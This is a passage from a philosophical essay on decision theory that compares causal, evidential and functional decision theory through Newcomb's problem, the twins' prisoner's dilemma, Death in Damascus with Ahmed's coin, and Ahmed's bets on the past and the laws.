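Yudkowsky applies the point to Newcomb's problem by describing how a predictor might work. Andy is a human mind running on a computer. Experimenters copy him and his surroundings just after seven in the morning, run the copy, and fill box B only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at eight. He and the copy both hear the same recording, saying that the experimenters have already filled box B or left it empty.

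An observer who has examined Andy's complete state at seven, but has not computed what he will choose, still expects Andy and the copy to make the same choice. Her graph needs a variable for the output of Andy's decision process, with an arrow to each of their choices. If she is 60% confident that Andy will take one box, she should be 60% confident that box B is full. Andy should use the same graph when he predicts his own choice.

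A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky stresses that using the enlarged graph doesn't commit anyone to his decision rule. The graph only assigns probabilities, and he thinks it is easier to argue about what people should believe than about what they should do.

The twins show why the verdict stays the same. Suppose their graph now has a variable for the output of their shared program, with an arrow to each action. The agent gives a credence of 0.5 to the output being "cooperate", and each machine errs 1% of the time, as before. To evaluate cooperating, she intervenes on her act, which deletes every arrow into it, including the new one. Her twin's action is not downstream of hers, so the probability that the twin cooperates stays at 0.5:

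- Cooperate: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
- Defect: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Defecting wins by 1, exactly as it did without the new variable.

Now suppose she intervenes on the program's output instead. The change passes along both arrows. If she sets the output to "cooperate", both twins cooperate with probability 0.9801, both defect with probability 0.0001, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.0099. Setting it to "defect" reverses these figures:

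- Output "cooperate": 0.9801 × 2 + 0.0099 × 0 + 0.0099 × 3 + 0.0001 × 1 = 1.99
- Output "defect": 0.0001 × 2 + 0.0099 × 0 + 0.0099 × 3 + 0.9801 × 1 = 1.01

Cooperating now wins. The new variable corrects the forecasts, and moving the intervention changes the advice. Both steps are necessary, since nobody can intervene on a variable that the graph lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares take both in functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision algorithm instead of her physical acts. (In Newcomb's problem, one could instead move the intervention back to the disposition, which the graph already includes. That is a different repair.)

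The argument from the Markov condition therefore strongly supports adding the new variable, but it doesn't support intervening on it. Critics need a further argument about choice, and Yudkowsky offers one about Bob, a causal decision theorist. Bob watches a thousand games of Newcomb's problem and finds that he can always tell from a player's choice what is in box B. When his own turn comes, he treats his choice as if nothing had caused it, and concludes that he would find box B empty if he took it alone. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case.

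Bob has a good answer. He treats himself like anyone else when he forecasts, so he agrees that if he turns out to take one box, that box is probably full. He deletes the arrows only to work out what an act would bring about, and he would do the same for another person's act. This makes him consistent, but it doesn't settle whether he is asking the right question about his options.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

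The case for taking both boxes can be set out in four premises:

1. By the time the agent chooses, box B is already full or already empty.
2. Nothing she can do now affects which it is.
3. If her act is correlated with something she cannot affect, the correlation gives her no reason to act.
4. Whether box B is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Both sides accept premises 1 and 4, and they accept premise 2 if "affects" means physical causation. The smoking lesion seems to support premise 3, because most people agree with CDT about that case. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about smoking, but they think a prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that a lesion does not. So they would say premise 2 is false in the sense of "affects" that premise 3 needs.

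A simpler objection from one-boxers is that they end up with the money. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to call these people "pre-rewarded", because the money arrives before the irrational act and is not an effect of it.

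A two-boxer can add that the taunt compares people who were offered different amounts. Suppose a thousand one-boxers and a thousand two-boxers face the 99% predictor. About 990 of the one-boxers find box B full, and so do about 10 of the two-boxers. Whether box B is full or empty, the two-boxers get $1,000 more than the one-boxers who found it the same way. The one-boxers have a much higher average only because almost all of them found box B full. One-boxers will reply that this is no accident, since the predictor sorted people by what they were going to choose.

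Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) develops the two-boxer's side through a debate between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe concludes that rational people are distinguished by how much wealth they create over the long run, not how much they have. This fits Lewis's complaint, since on the causal view a one-boxer doesn't create the million she collects. But a critic who thinks the prediction depends on the one-boxer's decision won't accept that she merely collects the money.

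Lewis didn't think that his answer should persuade one-boxers. To find out whether they had to accept it, he asked if a predictor could turn the tables on them by rewarding whatever evidential decision theorists consider irrational. He proved that this is impossible. For an evidential decision theorist, taking one box is irrational exactly when the million is less than 0.001 more probable given one box than given both. (That figure is the small prize divided by the large one.) There are three cases:

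- Suppose that taking one box is irrational. The predictor then leaves the million for people who he expects will take one box. If the agent trusts his predictions, the million is nearly certain given one box and nearly impossible given both, so taking one box is rational after all.
- Suppose that taking both boxes is irrational. The predictor then leaves the million for people who he expects will take both, and by the same reasoning taking both is rational.
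- Suppose that the acts are tied. The predictor then never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and the acts are not tied.

Each supposition contradicts itself. Someone who accepts CDT can therefore expect that a predictor will make rational people poor. An evidential decision theorist can't consistently expect this, because if she foresees a reward for a choice, that choice is rational by her standard. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate, and names Lewis and Horgan as earlier supporters. Horgan advocates one-boxing, so this view doesn't simply follow from a preference for two boxes.

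Yudkowsky and Soares are less willing to call the dispute a stalemate. According to them, James Joyce defended two-boxing in 1999 by analogy with the smoking lesion: an agent can't change the contents of the box by taking one box, just as she can't give herself the lesion by smoking, and we shouldn't think less of her because she faces a predictor that punishes rational dispositions. They accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. For example, a rule to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet would do very well if a predictor paid only people who followed it. But we already know that this rule is bad, because it gives terrible advice almost everywhere else. Saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

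They also deny that Newcomb's predictor resembles the one in the alphabet example, because it responds to what it expects people to do, regardless of how they decide. They informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and Newcomb's problem meets this standard. They think that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

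This answer relies on a notion of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot define precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishments depend only on acts, but the FDT agent would always be punished, while agents that follow other theories might not be. The informal definition also fails to answer Lewis's complaint. He can agree that the agent chooses what she does and that the predictor considers only acts, but he denies that choosing an act at eight gives her any control over a prediction made at seven.

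Yudkowsky recommends looking first at which agents end up with the most money and then working out from them what is reasonable. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raises a more general objection to judging theories by their followers' wealth, which is that people can receive outside rewards for irrational dispositions without the resulting acts becoming rational. If somebody paid you every time you sincerely believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, it would be good to be gullible, but the argument would still be fallacious.

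In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent who will face many problems over a lifetime, but he doubts that the answer tells us how to choose in any one of them. He also suggests that the engineer could change what agents care about instead of their decision rule. In his version of the twins case, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the engineer makes each prisoner care as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, each will consider their combined sentence. When her twin stays silent, that is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. When her twin confesses, it is ten years either way. A causal decision theorist with these concerns would stay silent. Schwarz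 concedes that she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that such situations practically never arise. His suggestion shows how to avoid a bad result without changing decision theories, but it doesn't help two selfish twins decide what to do.

### The precommitment contrast

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but he asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion, a question he thought might advance the debate. Most two-boxers say there is no difference. Yudkowsky answers that a causal decision theorist would want to bind herself in advance in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking lesion.

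Suppose she knows she will face both problems, and someone offers her two binding commitments. The first would make her take one box, and would take effect before the predictor makes its prediction. The second would stop her from smoking. Without the first commitment, she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. With it, she can expect $990,000, because the commitment causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. But the commitment not to smoke has no effect on whether she has the lesion. If half the population has the lesion, this commitment lowers her expected payoff from $501,000 to $500,000, so she should refuse it even if it is free.

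This answers Gibbard and Harper's claim that the two problems have the same structure. The problems' graphs match if they begin with the disposition and the lesion, but not if they also include the commitment. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the commitment to the disposition, and another runs from the disposition to the prediction. In the smoking case, an arrow runs from the commitment to the act, but none runs from the commitment to the lesion.

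So Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ, even by CDT's standards. It is harder to show that the difference matters to an agent who has made no commitment and is already standing in front of the boxes. Yudkowsky argues that it still matters, because the predictor is equally accurate about people who commit beforehand and people who decide on the spot. One-boxers in both groups receive the same payoff, apart from any cost of the commitment. When the payoff depends only on the act and not on when the agent decides, he calls her theory dynamically inconsistent if she would commit to an act beforehand but reject it when the time comes.

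Causal decision theorists reply that the agent hasn't changed her mind about anything. Yudkowsky gives them a useful comparison, a game that he takes from Edward McClennen. Row moves first and Column moves second, and each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Column holds back | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by exploiting Row, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and plays safe, and each gets 2. Column would therefore give up some of his payoff to bind himself to hold back, if Row could see him do it. His preferences are the same before and after Row moves. He wants to bind himself because it would influence Row, which it can no longer do once Row has moved. The agent in Newcomb's problem can describe her own commitment in the same way.

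Yudkowsky responds that the causal decision theorist wants an excuse she wouldn't accept from her opponent. He describes an experiment in which people drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. The first soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second gives them one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Ninety percent of the people who choose each flavour had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it.

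When an evidential decision theorist chooses her ice cream after drinking the soda, she values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, she would rather commit to vanilla, because an early commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She could answer a charge of inconsistency by saying that eating vanilla is worse news after the soda than before it. Yudkowsky thinks that few people would find this convincing, since the payoff is the same whenever she decides. By the same standard, he argues, the causal decision theorist cannot defend herself by saying that one-boxing has different causes and effects at different times.

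The parallel begs the question against CDT. A causal decision theorist thinks that news about the soda was never a reason to eat chocolate, but that the effect on the prediction was a good reason to commit to one box. She can therefore consistently reject one excuse and keep the other. Yudkowsky concedes that his argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", which is whether it matters that an agent causes a payoff or only that she receives it.

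The contrast also only partly supports the case for logical dependence. The commitment works through ordinary causes, since it changes the agent's disposition before the predictor examines it. A graph with no variable for an algorithm's output can show this. The same point about timing applies to the twins. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* observes that if programmers could alter one agent's code after copying it but before the game, they should make that agent defect, as CDT says. If they are writing the code that both agents will run, they should make it cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree with both recommendations.

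Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT because it advises its followers to stop using it in future problems of this kind, while continuing to use it in any that have already begun. They expect a correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce in conversation, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time. That position is coherent, since it can benefit someone to be the kind of person who carries out threats or keeps promises whatever the consequences, and it doesn't follow that carrying out a threat is sensible once it has failed.

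The two sides agree on nearly everything that can be calculated, including how likely box B is to be full for each kind of player, how much each kind wins on average, and how much an early commitment is worth. They disagree about whether an agent who is still deciding should treat a prediction computed from her algorithm as something her decision settles or as a fact she can no longer affect. Schwarz says of a similar dispute over blackmail that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The critics' strongest remaining argument may be against the hypotheticals that causal decision theorists use. If a predictor errs 1% of the time, a one-boxer can be unlucky and find the box empty. But an agent who imagines cooperating while her identical, deterministic twin defects is imagining something she knows cannot happen.

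## Supposing what the agent knows cannot happen: perfect prediction and determinism

CDT also relies on a scenario of this kind in cases other than the twins. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl, a causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes against a predictor he knows is perfect and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only box B, he replies that he would have left with nothing, because the box was empty. His answer describes a perfect predictor making a mistake, which Carl doesn't believe could happen. The mistake appears only in the hypothetical he uses to judge his choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this an impossible intervention.

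Carl can answer, as Bob could, that his hypothetical is not a forecast. Someone who is certain to stay at home can still work out that she would get wet if she went out. It also seems to matter little whether the predictor is perfect or nearly perfect. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) reports that Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that give different advice in the two cases. If Carl should take both boxes when the predictor errs once in a trillion games, it would be odd if removing that one error changed what he should do.

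The charge therefore requires a predictor that cannot err, not just one that has never erred. It also requires a case where the hypothetical does some harm by CDT's own standards. In Newcomb's problem, Carl can say that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, so his argument doesn't depend on how likely the predictor is to err.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's story of the man who has an appointment with Death is such a case. Yudkowsky and Soares set it in a deterministic world, where Death predicts people perfectly from detailed observation of the past. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. She values survival at $1,000,000, and she survives only if Death goes to the other city.

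| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

The agent knows that Death will be wherever she goes. Staying will therefore get her $0 and fleeing will cost her $1,000, so she might as well stay, as both EDT and FDT recommend.

CDT uses the whole table. If q is her probability that Death is in Damascus, her options score:

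- Stay: $1,000,000(1 − q)
- Flee: $1,000,000q − $1,000

Suppose she starts 90% confident that she will stay. Death is never wrong, so she is also 90% confident that he will be in Damascus (q = 90%). Staying then scores $100,000 and fleeing scores $899,000, so under CDT she should flee. But once she is 90% confident that she will flee, q falls to 10%. Staying now scores $900,000 and fleeing scores $99,000, so under CDT she should stay.

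Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that an agent in such a position has tried to choose too early. She should first process all the available information about what her acts would cause, and her own calculations are part of that information. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes his procedure roughly as follows:

1. She scores her options using her current beliefs.
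2. She becomes more confident that she will take the better-scoring option, but not certain.
3. She revises her beliefs about where Death is to match.
4. She scores the options again, and continues until the scores give her no reason to change her beliefs.

Whenever one option scores higher, she moves towards it, so she can stop only where the scores are equal:

$1,000,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q − $1,000

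q = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005

Her probability of staying equals q, so she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. The slightly higher risk of meeting Death in Damascus exactly offsets the cost of the journey, so each option scores $499,500.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce thinks she may go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius, who proposed a similar solution in 2008, thinks CDT determines only what she should believe. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she chooses with a pseudorandom device, whose result Death can predict but she can't. She dies in either city, and the device sends her to Aleppo 49.95% of the time, which also wastes $1,000.

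### The coin

The philosopher Arif Ahmed added another option in 2014. Before she decides, someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but not how it will land. (Fleeing is free in Ahmed's version, which makes no difference to the argument.) If she lets the coin choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival, and on average she gets:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

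If she doesn't buy it, she will certainly die.

CDT nevertheless tells her not to buy it. In its hypotheticals, tossing the coin is an even mixture of staying and fleeing, minus a dollar:

0.5 × $1,000,000(1 − q) + 0.5 × ($1,000,000q − $1,000) − $1 = $499,499

The unknown q cancels out. The average score of staying and fleeing is $499,500 whatever she believes, and the better of the two must score at least that much. So at every stage of her deliberation, some other option beats the coin by at least $1. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 for her pseudorandom choice, which is the same result if one counts staying as a $1,000 gain instead of fleeing as a $1,000 loss.)

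CDT's figure for the coin is correct, but its figures for going straight to one of the cities include a chance of survival that she knows she doesn't have. She gives up the coin's 50% chance of survival because going straight appears to offer the same chance for a dollar less.

A two-boxer can't defend refusing the coin by saying that tossing it is worse wherever Death is. If Death is in Damascus, tossing the coin is better than staying, and if he is in Aleppo, it is better than fleeing there. This makes the coin a better test than another case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. In that case, surviving in either city is worth $1,000 and dying there is worth nothing. Olympus is worth −$1 if she survives and $500 if she dies there, because she gets to talk to the gods. Death will be wherever she goes, so she would do best to climb. But wherever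 Death is, she would do better in either city than on Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing. Someone who takes both boxes against a perfect predictor will accept this, since they take both boxes for the same reason.

### Whether deliberation answers the coin case

Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* defends CDT by examining how deliberation ends. If the agent is exactly undecided, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. If Death can't foresee how it will break, indecision gives her the same 50% chance of surviving as the coin, and she is right not to spend a dollar on the coin. So the objection to CDT requires that Death can predict how she breaks ties but not how the coin lands.

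Schwarz argues that, in this version, indecision is not a stable end to deliberation. He uses a model from Skyrms in which the agent compares each option with the value of her current state of indecision. Normally that value is the average of the options' scores. But if Death can foresee how she will break the tie, being undecided between the cities means certain death, so every option looks better. Leaning towards one city makes the other look better, and if she is certain she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better. Because no state is stable, CDT may not recommend anything.

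He thinks this is awkward but has some intuitive appeal. Suppose she must give up both her arms to get the coin. If she is confident that she will toss it, she thinks Death had to choose a city without knowing where she would be. Walking straight to Aleppo would give her a fair chance of survival and let her keep her arms.

This reply rebuts the claim that CDT positively recommends certain death, but it doesn't get her to buy a coin for $1, which she should do. In the example of the arms, walking to Aleppo is safer only for someone who was going to toss the coin, and if this argument persuades her to walk, Death will have foreseen it. Schwarz grants that deciding to toss the coin has the highest value of all the unstable states, but choosing on that basis would require adding a rule to CDT.

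It also doesn't help to repeat that counterfactuals need not describe anything she thinks possible. She may be right that she would survive in the other city, but she can never act on it, because whichever city she settles on stops being the safe one.

Joyce maintains that it can be rational to choose an act one knows one will regret. That may be right when every option leads to the same kind of regret, but here the agent could have bought a 50% chance of survival for a dollar. Schwarz has asked for a theory that covers problems with no stable answer. In his example, Death is right only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who remains undecided. The agent should presumably just pick a city, though neither choice is stable. Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* also calls the proper causal response to pure instability an open problem, and says that risk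 aversion can't be the whole answer to Ahmed's case.

### Ahmed's bets

Determinism raises a similar problem without Death's unusual powers. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then those laws and the state of the universe long ago together determine what an agent will do now. Under CDT, she should hold both fixed because she can't influence either. But Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that she can't consistently hold both fixed while varying her choice.

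Ahmed turned this into two betting problems. In the first, which Sandgren and Williamson call Betting on the Past, the agent chooses between two bets. P is the proposition that the actual universe was once in a certain state and obeys certain laws. The agent knows that she will take the second bet if P is true and the first bet if P is false.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | $1 |
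| Second bet | $2 | −$10 |

CDT recommends the first bet, because it pays more whether or not P is true. But the agent knows that the first bet will get her $1 and the second $2. She could win $10 only by doing something that the past and the laws rule out. (Sandgren and Williamson describe the first bet as costing $1 if P is false, but they calculate with a gain of $1. The argument works either way.)

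The other case is Betting on the Laws. A scientist is almost certain that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She must end her paper by endorsing L or denying it, and she cares only about being right. Obviously she should endorse it. Ahmed argues that CDT permits her to deny it if she evaluates counterfactuals as Lewis did. On Lewis's account, the nearest world in which someone acts differently has the same past as ours until just before the act, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, sends things another way. There are two possibilities to consider:

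- Suppose L is true and she endorses it. In the nearest world where she denies L, a miracle has broken L, so L is false there and her denial is correct.
- Suppose she denies L, but L would have been true if she had endorsed it. The world where she endorses L has the same past as the actual world. If L were true in both, it would have led to the same choice in both. So L is actually false, and her denial is correct.

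Either way, if she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. Her probability for "I would be right if I denied L" is therefore at least as high as her probability for "I would be right if I endorsed L". Expected utility here depends only on the chance of being right, so CDT lets her deny a theory she firmly believes.

### Breaking a law or changing the past

One remedy is to keep the laws and let the past vary instead. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr defend accounts of this kind. On these accounts, if the scientist had denied L, L would still have been true, and the universe would have had a slightly different history. Dorr argues that this is less strange than it sounds because the differences are small and concern very specific facts, such as the exact arrangement of atoms long ago.

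Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, reply with a case about the past. A researcher who believes in determinism and is almost certain that the universe was once in state H must endorse or deny H in print. If different choices would have required a different past, as Dorr's account implies, Ahmed's argument works again with H in place of L, and she may deny H. Dorr's account therefore avoids the problem for beliefs about the laws but still faces it for beliefs about the exact past.

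Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep both the past and the laws fixed. The first uses impossible worlds, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. In the nearest world where the scientist denies L, the past and the laws are the same as ours, although together they entail that she endorses L. Apart from that inconsistency, the world is as orderly as it can be. Denying L is then correct exactly when L is false, and the expected utility of endorsing L is her probability that L is true.

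The second way reinterprets the bet. The scientist wants to know whether L is true of the actual world, not whether it would be true of a world where she had acted differently. Even if denying L would have required a miracle, L would still hold in the actual world, and she would lose the bet.

Both have drawbacks. Schwarz suggested something like the first in 2014 but worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. A critic of the second can stipulate that the bet concerns whatever laws would hold if she acted. Williamson and Sandgren answer that this isn't a genuine decision problem, because her act would make a difference to which dependency hypothesis is true. They admit that CDT doesn't usually require that acts make no such difference. The requirement is reasonable, but it avoids the counterexample by ruling the case out.

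Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, asks whether someone confident of a deterministic theory must affirm it, and whether an agent must take both boxes whenever doing so causally dominates taking one. A causal decision theorist will want to say yes to both, but the two answers conflict. Fusco responds to this dilemma in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* by treating laws as predictors and relying on the fact that an agent's causal expectations can change with her beliefs about her choice. The same dependence makes CDT unstable in Damascus, so the coin case matters to this defence too.

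### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Keeping the past and the laws fixed solves Betting on the Laws, but CDT still gives the wrong answer in Betting on the Past. Williamson and Sandgren give a simpler example of the same problem. A bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you don't actually take it. Refusing gets you nothing. If you think you are unlikely to bet, then according to standard CDT you should bet, even though you can only lose.

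Sobel and Joyce have replied that cases like Betting on the Past are not decisions. Joyce argues that an agent who divides up the possibilities so that each one settles her act is finding out what she will do rather than choosing. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case that has three options and three possible states, where each state rules out only one option. The first option would pay $100 in the state that rules it out and pays nothing otherwise. Each of the others pays $10 in both states that allow it. Every state leaves the agent a choice, so Joyce's reply doesn't apply. Yet if she is confident enough that the state ruling out the first option holds, CDT tells her to take that option, even though it can never pay her anything.

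One proposed solution, Selective Causal Decision Theory, adds two steps before the usual calculation. For each act, the agent first sets aside any state in which she knows the act would break the laws of nature. She then rescales her probabilities for the remaining states so that they add up to 1. In Betting on the Past, the first bet is then worth $1 and the second $2, so she takes the second.

This looks like EDT because the two theories use the same numbers in that case. Sandgren and Williamson say the reasons differ. Their agent ignores an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because her act is evidence against it. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, she ignores no outcomes and takes both boxes.

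They don't apply the theory to the Death case, but doing so is easy. If Death's accuracy follows from the laws, the agent ignores any outcome in which she and Death go to different cities. Staying scores $0, fleeing scores −$1,000, and the coin scores $499,499, so she buys the coin. But if the laws also guarantee the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor, taking one box scores $1,000,000 and taking both scores $1,000, so she takes one. The inventors of causal decision theory hoped it would recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can, and this version seems to justify the doubt.

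The theory also has trouble with near-certainty. Sandgren and Williamson consider an agent who is only 99% sure that the laws forbid an outcome. They suggest three possible rules but don't choose between them. She might ignore the outcome only if she is certain that the laws forbid it, only if she is confident enough that they do, or only if she knows that they do. If she needs certainty, a one-in-a-million chance that Death errs will stop her from buying the coin. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a cutoff, and a tiny change in her confidence could reverse its advice.

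In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says that only Betting on the Laws is a real challenge, and that his intuition about Betting on the Past, so far as he has one, favours CDT's answer.

### What to hold fixed

The two bets have different implications for intervention. In a causal graph for Betting on the Laws, there would be an arrow from L to whether the scientist is right, but none from her act to L. Intervening on her act therefore does not change the probability of L, so she endorses L. Ahmed's argument in that case is a problem for Lewis's account of counterfactuals, not for Pearl's operation. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow similarly blames theories of subjunctive supposition, rather than CDT, for some puzzles in which agents know the results of their choices in advance.

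Betting on the Past and the coin count against intervening on the act. Cutting the act's link to the past makes the agent's calculations include $10 she cannot win and an escape from Death that cannot happen. But she could instead intervene on the disposition that Death observed, and then his location would change along with hers.

Critics of CDT also can't object to it merely for using impossible suppositions. A deterministic agent who considers an act she won't perform has to suppose that the past, the laws or something else was different. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on impossible suppositions too, since an FDT agent considers what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it mathematically does not give. The critics' objection has to be that CDT's suppositions discard a connection on which the agent's payoff depends. The coin case supports that objection well, because the agent loses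 what she herself believes is a 50% chance of survival. But it doesn't show that the missing connection is logical. Death predicts her choice from an observation of her past state, and Betting on the Past involves no predictor or copy of the agent.

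## Repairs that keep a purely physical graph

Because Death predicts the agent's act by observing her past state, a causal decision theorist can look for ordinary causes that connect the act to the prediction. One option is to intervene on the disposition that the predictor examined rather than on the act. Another is to recognise that a predictor may work by simulating the agent, in which case she may be the simulation, and her act may cause the box in Newcomb's problem to be full.

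### Moving the intervention back

Pearl's method specifies how to evaluate an intervention, but not which variable to intervene on. In her 2009 blog post *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon compares three candidates. An agent could set her action, as in CDT. She could set her "innards", the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions, and work out what would follow from each kind of circuitry. Or she could set the output of her algorithm, which isn't a physical variable.

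Setting the innards amounts to intervening on the disposition. The steps are the same as before but start one variable earlier in the graph. In Newcomb's problem, the disposition causes both the choice and the prediction, so intervening on it changes both, and the agent takes one box.

Her scores are the same as EDT's, but she calculates them differently, as the smoking lesion shows. The lesion influences the agent's disposition, which influences whether she smokes. When she sets her disposition, she deletes the arrow from the lesion to it, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever disposition she considers, and she smokes. This repair recommends taking one box and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could choose. It treats the two problems differently for the same reason that a causal decision theorist would pay to bind herself in Newcomb's problem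 but not in the smoking lesion.

The repair also gets the agent in Damascus to buy the coin. If Death reads her disposition perfectly, only a disposition to toss the coin gives her a chance of survival. But the repair doesn't help with Betting on the Past. The ancient state of the universe came before her disposition as well as her act, so she still holds it fixed and takes the worse bet.

According to Salamon, an agent who sets her innards will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate. Suppose the other player scans her, predicts her choice with 99% accuracy, and makes the choice he predicts. With the twins' payoffs, her expected payoff is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 if she is disposed to cooperate and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 if she is disposed to defect. If he can't scan her, she treats his choice as independent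 of hers and defects, even if his circuitry is identical to hers.

Kenny Easwaran's 2021 classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories also sorts them by the point at which the agent intervenes. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers could agree about the graph and how to intervene in it, and disagree only about where. But the graph doesn't determine how far back the intervention should go. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who intervened on the lesion would choose not to have it, and would probably refrain from smoking as a result. Nobody thinks she can choose whether to have the lesion, so a defender of this repair has to explain why she can choose her disposition.

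### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent dispositions systematically by giving each ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism. The mechanism sets the probability of each of the variable's values given the variable's ordinary parents. In the sidewalk example, the mechanism of Wet might be the paving and drains, which determine how rain and the sprinkler affect the sidewalk. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which determines what she does given what she observes.

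Leaving out the mechanism for the payoff, their graph of Newcomb's problem is:

- Decision rule → Choice
- Decision rule → Prediction mechanism
- Prediction mechanism → Prediction
- Choice → Payoff
- Prediction → Payoff

The agent can now intervene on her rule R instead of her choice, and pick the rule r with the highest E[U | do(R = r)]. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory "updateless CDT" because, unlike ordinary CDT, it leaves out what the agent has observed, which matters if she has already seen an effect of the prediction. They compare six theories in three problems:

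| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

"Updateful" theories take the agent's observations into account. Updateless EDT conditions on the agent's rule instead of intervening on it. The two versions of FDT use a graph in which changing the agent's rule also changes the rule of anyone who runs the same code.

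Updateless CDT is the physical repair, and it takes one box but still defects against a twin. In the twins' graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both rules:

- Source code → Her rule → Her action
- Source code → Twin's rule → Twin's action

On the physical reading, her rule is the runnable program that her own machine compiled from the source code. Intervening on her rule deletes the arrow from the source code to her rule and changes only her machine. The twin's rule isn't downstream of hers, so the probability that the twin cooperates stays fixed, and defecting wins by 1, as it did when she intervened on her act.

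If she intervened further back, on the source code, and set it to cooperate, both twins would cooperate and her payoff would be 2 instead of 1. This is still a physical intervention, but it is even harder to regard as her choice, because the programmers wrote the code before either twin began to deliberate. It also requires a common origin. Two machines that came to run the same program independently, like the calculators built by humans and aliens, have no shared source code to intervene on.

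The physical reading has one clear advantage. MacDermott and colleagues explain that researchers could in principle discover the effects of a decision rule by randomly assigning rules to similar agents and recording how well the agents do. Nobody knows how to run such an experiment for the logical reading.

### Whether an agent can choose her past disposition

The predictor examined the agent's disposition at seven, and the agent chooses at eight. A causal decision theorist will object that by eight the agent can't change what her disposition was at seven, just as she can't change what is in the box. If she supposes that her disposition was different and then reasons forward to a full box, she is backtracking, which Lewis's theory excludes. On this view, the repair gives good advice to someone designing an agent, or to someone training herself before the predictor arrives, but not to someone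 in front of the boxes. Salamon herself puts "choose" in quotation marks when she says that such agents choose their innards.

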